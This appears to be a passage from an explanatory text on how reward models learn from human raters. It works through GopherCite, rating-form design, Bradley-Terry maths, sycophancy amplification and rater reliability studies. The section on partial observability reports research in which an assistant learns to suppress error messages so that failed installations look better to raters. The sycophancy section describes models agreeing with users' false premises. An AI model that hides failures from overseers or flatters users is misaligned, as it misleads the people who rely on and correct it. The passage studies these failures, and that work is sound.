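| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Compare with other raters | One verdict per item usually suffices |
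| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Don't expect agreement | Keep the spread of opinion |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Majority rule is a starting point, but the choice needs a moral argument |

Coyne would treat a medication dose as a question of fact on which raters give evidence, and a chatbot's tone as largely its designers' decision. A single instruction can blur these roles. OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that this left them unsure whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Suppose a developer's guide tells raters to treat the Aldermoor encyclopedia as authoritative. A rater in the extension role should approve 1847, while a rater giving evidence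 should mention the centenary. If the form doesn't specify the role, the reward model learns from a mixture of both kinds of response. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree, but he doesn't test it.

Raters who rely on the same source can agree with each other by repeating its errors, so an evidence task about facts also needs gold labels. These labels come from a better source, such as the town records, not the designers' opinions, so using them doesn't turn the task into an extension task.

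### GopherCite: training on support

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that the AI company DeepMind built around the question of whether the evidence shown supports an answer. The 280-billion-parameter language model drew on pages from Google Search and gave a short answer with a quotation from one of them. The software restricted quotations to the exact words of the page. The researchers wanted raters to be able to judge an answer without doing their own research.

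Raters saw two answers to a question, each with its quotation. They marked an answer "plausible" if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. They marked it "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater needed extra information or knew that it was false. Raters then chose the answer they preferred, with ties allowed.

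An answer could pass one test and fail the other. GopherCite once answered that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. The quotation it gave contained the same claim, so the answer was supported but not plausible. Another answer gave a plausible exact date for an event in a poem, but it was unsupported because the quoted lyrics contained no date.

"Supported" mainly measures warrant, with a limited check on truth. Raters could reject a claim they knew to be false, but they could not pass a claim they knew to be true if its quotation was weak. The researchers kept only raters who agreed with their preferences on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons, so in Coyne's terms they selected raters for extension while asking them a question about evidence.

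The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, it received the quotation without the full document, so it could not directly detect a passage that misrepresented the rest of the page. GopherCite's best versions generated many candidate answers and returned the one with the highest reward score. Raters judged the returned answers both supported and plausible for 80% of 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of fact-seeking questions, and for 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest reward scores, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

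A set of comparison answers gives unusually clear evidence that the raters' marks depended on the quotation supplied with an answer. The researchers paired the reference answers from Natural Questions with different quotations, which changed the evidence but not the truth of the answers. With the passage that the dataset's own annotators had chosen, 83.5% of the answers counted as supported and plausible. The figure was 51.3% with the sentence whose wording best matched the question and answer, 19.1% with the first sentence of the article, and 3.5% with a random sentence from the article.

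Raters judged the same GopherCite answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers, in two separate tasks. In one, raters saw the supporting quotations and marked 59.3% of the answers as supported and plausible. In the other, raters saw the answers without quotations, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and marked only 22.4% as truthful. Even if every answer marked truthful was also marked supported and plausible, more than three-fifths of the supported and plausible answers, or at least 36.9% of all the answers, were not marked truthful.

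For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true, although the instructions told them to fail answers they knew to be false. The training data didn't cover cases like these, so better examples might have partly solved the problem.

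The format also caused part of the problem, because a true answer has nothing to quote if no page states that Red Bull can't make people grow wings. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because it found a page that debunked the myth. TruthfulQA concentrates on awkward questions like these, so its results don't give the error rate for ordinary ones. But Menick and colleagues warn of problems that could affect any topic, including unreliable web pages and selective quotation. For example, an answer might convincingly cite one study when several others had failed to replicate it.

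Jülich reports that in a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political search queries, source citations and similar cues did not significantly increase how often people chose to check an answer. GopherCite's raters had to judge each quotation, but ordinary users can click a thumbs up without doing so. Adding citations to a product may therefore do little to make its users' ratings depend on the evidence.

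### Standards that allow for missing evidence

Evans and colleagues propose a rule against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The rule aims at truth but allows for what the system could feasibly have known. Evaluators should consider what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field, but not why the system made the statement.

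This standard differs from rater warrant in the Aldermoor case. If the model had only the misprinted encyclopedia, and good reason to trust it, answering 1847 was not negligent. If the model also had the town records, and current systems could compare the two sources, the same answer might well be negligent. A rater with only the encyclopedia would still be right to accept it. To apply the standard, a developer therefore needs to record what information the model had as well as what the rater had.

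A statement that is more likely true than not can still fail if it is worded with much more certainty than the evidence supports. Evans and colleagues would permit almost any claim with suitable caveats, including an unconventional one that mentions the opposing consensus. They recognise that this could fill answers with tiresome caveats, but expect users to prefer systems that don't overuse them.

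Jülich's stricter rule for high-stakes public questions requires the system to present a certificate containing grounds that people can check and contest. The certificate must concern the case at hand and settle it under a declared standard. If the system answers "Undetermined" instead, it gives a reason, such as missing evidence, too little computing time or a conflict between adequate certificates.

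In Jülich's corruption example, payments to the cabinet secretary count as material if they are worth at least $500,000. Early records put their value between $300,000 and $800,000, so they may or may not reach the threshold. Later records narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, which is entirely above it. The system still needs grounds for the other parts of the accusation, including a link between the payments and the leases. It can't deny the accusation just because proof is lacking, since a denial needs its own certificate.

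A certificate doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. If a respected encyclopedia is enough to meet the declared standard, the answer 1847 could meet it because of the Aldermoor misprint. If the standard also required a search for contrary records, the system might find a railway guide giving 1874, and would then have to resolve the conflict or answer "Undetermined". The rule is a design proposal, and checking certificates could take a lot of work. The rule also requires someone to identify the separate claims in an answer, a problem Jülich doesn't solve for open-ended text.

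### What a forced choice leaves out

Jülich proves that, under his assumptions, a system guaranteed to give a certified yes or no for every case in its scope must amount to a procedure that can settle all of those cases with checkable grounds. If no such procedure exists, the designers have to issue verdicts without adequate grounds, treat a lack of proof as a denial, remove the difficult cases from the scope, or allow "Undetermined".

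A rating form that requires a choice between two answers creates a similar problem. Suppose one answer gives 1847 and the other gives 1874, and the rater's encyclopedia has no entry for the bridge. The rater can't justify either year but still has to choose, and picks 1874, perhaps because that answer reads better. Another rater, whose encyclopedia correctly gives 1874, picks the same answer. The two labels are identical, so no calculation on them can distinguish the guess from the informed choice.

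Allowing ties helps only a little, because a rater might record a tie when both answers are well supported or when neither is. GopherCite's reward model treated a tie as an even chance that either answer would win, which doesn't show whether the answers were any good. The researchers could recover some of that information because raters had also judged each answer separately. Developers who want to know when neither answer was warranted need to include these separate judgements in the form, whatever reward they later decide to give for abstaining.

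### A worked rating form

Coyne recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions, each with suitable raters and instructions, and cites evidence that ratings of separate aspects outperform a single overall rating. For factual answers, a form can separate support, truth and preference with three questions:

1. For each claim, using only the sources shown: do they support it, contradict it, or leave it unsettled?
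2. For each claim, using everything you know: is it true, is it false, or can you not tell? What are your grounds?
3. For the two answers as a whole, leaving accuracy aside: which do you prefer for clarity and tone, or do you have no preference?

Suppose a user asks when the Aldermoor bridge opened and why its arches have lasted. Answer A is friendly, gives 1847 and credits the lime mortar. Answer B is curt and gives only the year, 1874. One of these dates is a misprint that appears in the encyclopedia, which doesn't mention mortar. The rater grew up in the town and knows the correct year because they remember the bridge's centenary.

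| Item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening year: support | 1847: supported | 1874: contradicted |
| Opening year: truth | False, because the rater remembers the centenary in 1974 | True, on the same grounds |
| Reason the arches lasted: support | Lime mortar: unsettled | No claim |
| Reason the arches lasted: truth | Cannot tell | No claim |
| Clarity and tone | Preferred | Not preferred |

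If the developer had asked only for a preference, this rater might have chosen A for its tone or B for its date, and the form wouldn't have recorded why. Here, the verdicts on support and truth conflict on the opening year, so the question is a possible divergence case and the developer should send it to someone who can check the town records. The developer shouldn't reward 1874 on the rater's word alone, since childhood memories can also be wrong. The rater's answer on the mortar claim was "cannot tell", which doesn't mean "false", so the developer should send that claim to an engineer or leave it out of the accuracy data.

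The form takes longer than a single click, and the same rater may answer differently on another day. A developer with a limited budget could use the full form on a random sample of comparisons and on every question where a mistake would have serious consequences.

The raters' three sets of answers still have to be combined to train one model, so someone has to decide how much a pleasant tone counts against an unsupported date. A single preference question leaves that decision to each rater, who may weigh the two differently from one comparison to the next. With separate questions, the developer can set a rule in advance, for example that tone decides between two responses only when neither contains a claim that the sources contradict. In the Aldermoor case, that rule would prevent response B, with its contradicted date, from losing on tone alone, and the year would be checked in the archive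 before either response earned a reward.

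## Working out what a reward model can learn from raters

Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The formula is simple enough that we can work out what a reward model would learn under ideal conditions, and where the truth of an answer enters the calculation.

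### From choices to scores

Let r(A) and r(B) be the reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r, which turns any score into a positive number. Lambert shows that dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form:

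P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps carry information.

To fit the scores, the developer computes a loss for each comparison, which is a number that measures how badly the reward model predicted the rater's choice:

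loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and "chosen" and "rejected" are the answers the rater picked and passed over. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen answer is 3 points ahead and rises to 3.05 if it is 3 points behind. Fitting minimizes the average loss.

Now suppose that a great many raters compare A with B, and that a share p of them prefer A. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then:

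L(d) = −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d))

The first term comes from the raters who chose A and the second from those who chose B. The slope of this curve is σ(d) − p. When σ(d) is below p, widening the gap reduces the loss, and when σ(d) is above p, widening the gap increases it. The loss is therefore smallest when σ(d) equals p, which means:

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this result for all pairs of answers at once. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also assumes that some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, which isn't always true. If 70% of raters prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the formula requires 84% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores fits all three comparisons,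 and the reward model can only approximate them.

The result contains no information about the answers beyond the raters' choices. A true answer and a false one get the same score if raters split evenly between them, or if raters never compare them directly but treat them alike in comparisons with other answers.

The same loss can also train a reward model to track truth. Lambert describes developers who use it on maths problems, always marking a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. The scores then follow correctness as closely as the marking does.

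### What training does to a 70% preference

Suppose 70% of raters prefer the false answer about the Aldermoor bridge, 1847, and 30% prefer the true one, 1874. With enough comparisons, the reward model scores the false answer higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

The developer then optimises the language model for high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new probabilities of answers match the starting ones and grows as they move apart. The goal is to maximise the average score minus w times the KL divergence, where w is the penalty weight. A smaller w allows greater optimisation strength. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/w) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two answers, this gives:

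new odds of 1847 = starting odds × exp(d/w)

If the model starts by giving each of the two years half the time, the starting odds are 1. With a weight of 1, the new odds are 7 to 3, so the trained model gives the false year 70% of the time, as often as raters preferred it. With a weight of 0.25, the new odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so it gives the false year about 97% of the time.

The calculation works the same way when raters are right. If 70% prefer 1874, a model trained with a weight of 0.25 gives the true year about 97% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model's answer matches the raters' majority, whether that majority is right or wrong, if the model gave both answers equally often before training.

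| Raters in the majority | Weight 1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Strong optimisation can therefore make a trained model more accurate than its raters on questions where most of them are right, but it makes the model less accurate than they are on questions where most are wrong. It also hides the raters' disagreement, because users who hear the same year 97% of the time can't tell that three raters in ten rejected it.

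The result also depends on how often the model gives the false year before training. If it starts at 1%, the same scores and a weight of 0.25 raise this to 23%. Real training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution, so these figures illustrate how the pressure works but don't predict what a particular product will do.

### What adding raters does

More comparisons measure the raters' preference more precisely but don't change it. If 70% of raters prefer the false year, a million comparisons will give about the same score gap as a thousand.

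Majority voting can make labels more accurate. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the true answer and their mistakes are independent. Three raters are all right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven raters, this rises to 92%. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which also shows that voting makes labels less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each rater has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of eleven 8%.

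Majority voting doesn't improve accuracy when raters all rely on the same misleading source. If they follow an encyclopedia that is right on 70% of questions, their majority answer will also be right on 70%, no matter how many raters vote.

Two sets of labels can therefore be equally accurate and still produce very different models. Suppose both sets are 70% correct. In the first, raters make independent mistakes, so about 70% of them choose the true answer on each question. Training from even odds with a weight of 0.25 then gives about 97% true answers. In the second, raters always follow a source that is wrong on 30% of questions. Because the raters all agree, the score gap keeps widening until fitting stops, and the trained model nearly always repeats the source. About 70% of its answers are true, and further optimisation won't raise that share.

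A developer who knows only that the labels are 70% accurate can't tell which of these outcomes to expect. It would help to know whether raters make the same mistakes on the same questions, but finding out requires gold labels and several raters per question.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unlike a misprinted encyclopedia, the evidence that reaches the rater can change with an AI system's actions when the system carries out a task on a computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

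In their setting, the rater sees only a log of what the system did. Several courses of events could have produced the same log, and the rater has a belief about how likely each one is. The rater chooses the log with the higher expected value under that belief, with some Bradley-Terry noise. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The fitted reward model therefore gives each course of events the value the rater would expect from its log, and training maximises how good the logs look to the rater.

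In one of their examples, an assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failed attempt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rater values a skipped installation at 0, a visible failure at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, because hiding makes the fault harder to find. If the rater believes that a silent log conceals a failure with probability q, and otherwise reflects a skipped installation, the rater values that log at −6q. This is better than −5 when q is below 5/6, so training favours hiding a failure over showing it unless the rater is more than about 83% sure that the silent log conceals one.

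Even a careful rater can make this mistake. If earlier assistants were hiding a failure in one of every ten silent logs, the rater had good reason to estimate the rate at 10%. Training then makes hiding more common, so the estimate becomes too low. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and real performance would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic.

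They define two failures by comparing the trained system with one that behaves in the truly best way, using two kinds of error. Overestimation is how far the rater's expected value exceeds the true value, and underestimation is how far it falls short. Both are averaged over everything the system does.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained system looks better to the rater than the best one, and the rater overestimates it more.
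- **Overjustification:** the trained system is truly worse than the best one, but the rater underestimates it less.

Lang and colleagues take deception to mean systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so "deceptive" here doesn't imply an intention to deceive.

Overjustification is less intuitive, because the rater ends up better informed. In another example, the assistant installs Python and then the NumPy package. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message. A suspicious rater takes this to mean the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant gets a higher rating if it prints a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan next steps.

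Their main theorem says that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects a system that looks best but isn't, in place of one that is best but doesn't look it. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. It follows from a simple identity, in which every quantity is an average:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The selected system has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so its overestimation minus its underestimation must be larger. This means its overestimation is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation is lower, which is overjustification. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference methods, which also learn from what the rater saw.

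The two installation examples were checked with simulated raters. In the CUDA example, the system switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy results matched the predictions in all but four settings. These tiny simulations confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often it occurs in practice.

### Modelling what the rater believed

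If a reward model goes wrong because it leaves out what the rater believed, an obvious remedy is to include those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an older experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could credit their approval to grasping instead of to what the hand had actually done.

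Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. They assume that the value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the rater cares about it. The rater's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the rater believes are present. If the developer knows what the rater believed, they can infer the weights from the feedback and then apply them to the features actually present.

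Suppose a rater rates a valid program 2 but misses a vulnerability in it. The same rater spots the vulnerability in another valid program and rates that one −3. The first rating shows that validity is worth 2 to this rater, so the second shows that a vulnerability is worth −5. The developer can correct the first program's value to −3, even though the rater never noticed its vulnerability.

The second program is essential because if the rater never noticed a vulnerability in any program, the ratings would contain no information about how much the rater minds vulnerabilities. The ratings could even come from a rater who likes them. Lang and Forré call a model of the rater's beliefs complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity of this kind about the value of any behaviour. The model is guaranteed to be complete if the features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting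 combinations of features that the rater believed they saw.

Lang and colleagues had already found that knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages, so the feedback can only be used to infer an average value for the two. Accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where standard RLHF failed. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory implied that some ambiguity would remain. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

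Developers rarely know exactly what raters believe. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of their beliefs can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but they don't test this.

Another limit, which matters most for factual questions, is that the method recovers only what the rater values. In the Aldermoor case, it could show that the rater wanted the correct year and approved 1847 only because of the encyclopedia. To reward the right answer, the developer would still have to find out that the bridge opened in 1874.

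### When training increases agreement with a false premise

Users can also influence what raters reward by stating a view in the prompt. Sycophancy means agreeing with that view even though it is wrong, as when a user mistakenly writes "I'm fairly sure the bridge opened in 1847" and the model agrees. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes this more common.

They divide the possible answers to such a prompt into those that agree with the false premise and those that correct it. Let a be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let M1 be the average of exp(r/w) among agreeing answers, M0 the same average among correcting answers, and Z the average over all answers. Under ideal optimisation:

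change in the share of agreeing answers = a(1 − a)(M1 − M0) / Z

Agreement therefore rises exactly when M1 is greater than M0. With a starting share of one half, a penalty weight of 1 and a score gap of ln(7/3), the formula gives a change of 0.2, which matches the rise from 50% to 70% agreement in the earlier example. Because of the factor a(1 − a), training has little effect on a model that already corrects the premise almost every time, unless the score gap is large relative to the penalty weight.

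When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average score. Strong optimisation gives more influence to rare answers with very high scores, which can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually tactful, score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If agreement starts at 50%, a weight of 5 raises it to 51%, but the stronger optimisation at a weight of 1 lowers it to 15%, because training concentrates on the tactful corrections. A few exceptionally flattering answers could instead increase agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score.

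The scores come from raters, so the researchers also asked which bias in the raters' choices makes agreement score higher. The relevant bias is the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, taken only over comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula can fit the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, the bias has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

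Counting how often agreement wins isn't enough to predict whether training will make a model more sycophantic. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so grovelling that they win 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds of agreement winning are about −0.09, so agreeing answers get a slightly lower average score, and weak optimisation would make the model less sycophantic.

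Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, even if they know that the user is wrong. They may also share the user's mistake, perhaps because both relied on the same encyclopedia. Giving raters better evidence would help with shared mistakes but not with a preference for supportive answers. A reward model can't distinguish the two causes from the raters' choices alone. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens with a thumbs-up button. They found that public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the false-premise prompts they tried.

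#### The proposed correction

The correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false premise. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is w × ln(M1/M0), or zero if M1 isn't greater than M0. In the example where agreement scores 0.85 higher, the penalty is 0.85, which cancels the advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training the least, as measured by KL divergence. Because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, they also describe a single penalty that prevents an increase on average.

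The correction keeps agreement from rising above its starting level, but it doesn't make the model truthful. If the model agreed with false premises half the time before training, it may still do so afterwards. The developer also has to know which premises are false, and that information comes from outside the ratings. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement too, but users often imply their views instead of stating them, and optimisation may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues leave testing their version to future work, although they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

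*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy because the problem lies in asking which answer is better. The theorems don't support this. More data from the same biased raters won't help, but the same training reduces sycophancy if raters prefer corrections to agreement by a sufficient margin. Cheng recommends asking what is wrong with an answer, arguing that people can verify factual errors independently. That may well discourage raters from rewarding flattery, but a rater with the misprinted encyclopedia would still report 1874 as an error.

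### Whether truth has a gradient

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that approval training is indifferent to truth by design. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't care what the truth is. According to DeVilling, raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and penalise admissions of uncertainty. He says this produces "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes the model towards true answers.

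DeVilling presents this as a conceptual argument, without new data, but the Bradley-Terry result can be used to test it. Suppose a false answer is better written than a true one, so 70% of the raters who judge by style prefer the false one. The other raters check a reliable source and always choose the true answer. The table shows what happens as the share of checkers grows, when training starts from even odds with a weight of 0.25.

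| Raters who check | Raters who choose the true answer | Score of the true answer minus the false one | True answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 | 3% |
| 20% | 44% | −0.24 | 28% |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 | 92% |

DeVilling's claim holds in the first row. No rater's choice depends on which answer is true, so swapping the facts while keeping the wording would leave the scores unchanged. In the second row, truth affects the reward because the checkers reduce the false answer's advantage. The effect is too small to outweigh the false answer's better writing, so training still favours it. Anyone who looked only at the trained model might conclude that truth had no influence. The true answer scores higher once more than two-sevenths of the raters (about 29%) check.

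The table also assumes that the source is right. If the checkers use the misprinted encyclopedia, more checking moves the reward towards 1847. The reward then depends on the entry and not on the bridge's real date, even though the raters are careful and want the right answer. Truth affects the fitted scores only to the extent that it affects what raters choose, mainly through the evidence they have and use.

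DeVilling's proposed remedy fits this conclusion better than the claim of indifference does. It includes training raters to penalise unjustified assertions and collecting preferences that reward appropriate uncertainty. This could work only if raters' choices can carry information about evidence. If they can, indifference to truth results from particular instructions and working conditions, not from approval training itself.

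The argument is stronger for how confidently a model speaks. DeVilling points out that a model's internal probabilities can be accurate while its wording misleads. If a model is right on 70% of a set of questions but answers them all without hedging, users have no warning about the other 30%. Suppose two answers both give the year 1874, one flatly and one with a hedge that the evidence justifies. Checking the year gives raters no reason to prefer either. If 70% of raters prefer the flat answer because it sounds more expert, the reward model scores it 0.85 higher, and strong training almost eliminates the hedge. To prevent this, raters would have to judge whether the wording matches the strength of the evidence.

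All these calculations assume that raters have compared enough answers to determine every score. If an answer is unlike any that raters compared, its score may also depend on what the reward model retains from pretraining.

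## Testing the reward model where truth and warrant come apart

A developer can test whether a reward model's scores track truth, what raters can justify, or cues such as confident prose by comparing its scores for answers that differ in one respect at a time.

### The matched-answer test

The test needs factual questions with verified answers, and a record of the answer, if any, that the raters' source gives to each. Suppose a developer collects 300 questions about when different bridges opened. The raters' encyclopedia gives the right year for 100 bridges, the wrong year for another 100, and has no entry for the rest. Most of the work goes into finding the 100 wrong entries, because someone has to check the encyclopedia against town records.

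For each question, the developer writes several short answers from one template, changing a single detail each time. The developer can give the true year or a false one, state it flatly or with a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but", or cite a page unrelated to the bridge. The developer can also change the prompt so that the user suggests the false year. The reward model scores every answer, and the developer averages the scores for each kind of answer, as in this invented example.

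| Answer | Encyclopedia right | Encyclopedia wrong | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| True year, flat | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| False year, flat | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| True year, hedged | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| True year, with an irrelevant citation | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| True year, after the user suggests the false one | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| False year, after the user suggests it | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The last two rows use a different prompt, so they should be compared with each other and not with the rows above them.

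The true year scores 1.2 higher than the false one when the encyclopedia is right and 0.9 lower when it is wrong. Let t be the advantage a year gets from being true, and s the advantage it gets from being in the encyclopedia. If the two advantages add, then t + s = 1.2 and t − s = −0.9, so t is 0.15 and s is 1.05, which means the encyclopedia's support counts seven times as much as truth. Bridges without an entry are a check on this estimate because only t should matter for them, and their gap is small, at 0.1.

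A hedge lowers the score by 1.1 points in every column, and an irrelevant citation raises it by 0.4. When the user suggests the false year, the true year's score falls by 0.7 points relative to the false year's. For example, where the encyclopedia is right, the true year's lead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.5.

On these numbers, the reward model's scores mainly track what the raters had grounds to accept, with a heavy penalty for hedging. The penalty is hardest to defend where the encyclopedia has no entry, because an unhedged guess outscores a hedged one even though nobody relying on the encyclopedia has grounds for either year. Even where the encyclopedia is right, a hedged true answer (0.9) scores barely higher than an unhedged false one (0.8).

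Real reward models will usually show a mixture, but the pure patterns look like this:

| If the score follows | Encyclopedia right | Encyclopedia wrong | No entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | True year higher | True year higher | True year higher |
| Rater warrant | True year higher | False year higher | Years about equal, hedged answers above flat ones |
| Cues that give no warrant | Years about equal, large gaps for cues | Years about equal, large gaps for cues | Years about equal, large gaps for cues |

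The false years have to be as plausible as the true ones, or the reward model may only be penalising odd dates. It also helps to use several templates. Reporting how often the true answer scores higher is useful too, because a few very large gaps can dominate the average difference in score. The test can't show where a reward model picked up a misprint, since the raters may have passed it on or the pretraining data may have included the same encyclopedia.

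### Whether the labels are stable

Researchers should check the labels behind a reward model before testing it, because a label that the rater would reverse next week carries little information about truth or warrant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such instability in two public collections of ratings. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater probably had no real preference.

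In the other collection, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the cases where a rater had scored both prompts in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues then compared how much each rater's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. They classed raters with a high ratio of the first to the second as inconsistent. Removing those raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average.

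The flips show that the labels depend heavily on who does the rating, but they don't show that the filtered labels are better. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 majority verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The consistency measure is also debatable, because prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones may therefore look less consistent than one who condemns them all. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

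None of this gives an error rate for factual labels, because the PluriHarms raters judged how harmful requests were, and they couldn't look up where harm begins. For many factual questions, a rater can look up the answer twice and find the same thing, so one would expect fewer reversals, although these data can't confirm that. Stable labels can also be wrong, as with the Aldermoor misprint.

The method still applies to factual work, where a reversal suggests that the rater guessed or didn't check. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer would then need gold labels to find the mistakes that raters make both times.

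### Raters and assertive wording

Confident wording can hide errors even from raters who are looking for them. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some models were also told to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters, who didn't see these instructions, checked each answer for various kinds of error, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 answers themselves. The table excludes answers where the model refused the request.

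| Instruction to the model | Raters marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors and received the fewest error marks. Even if every mark was correct, the raters caught only about a tenth of the errors in assertive answers, compared with a fifth in ordinary answers and just over half in cautious ones. These fractions are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

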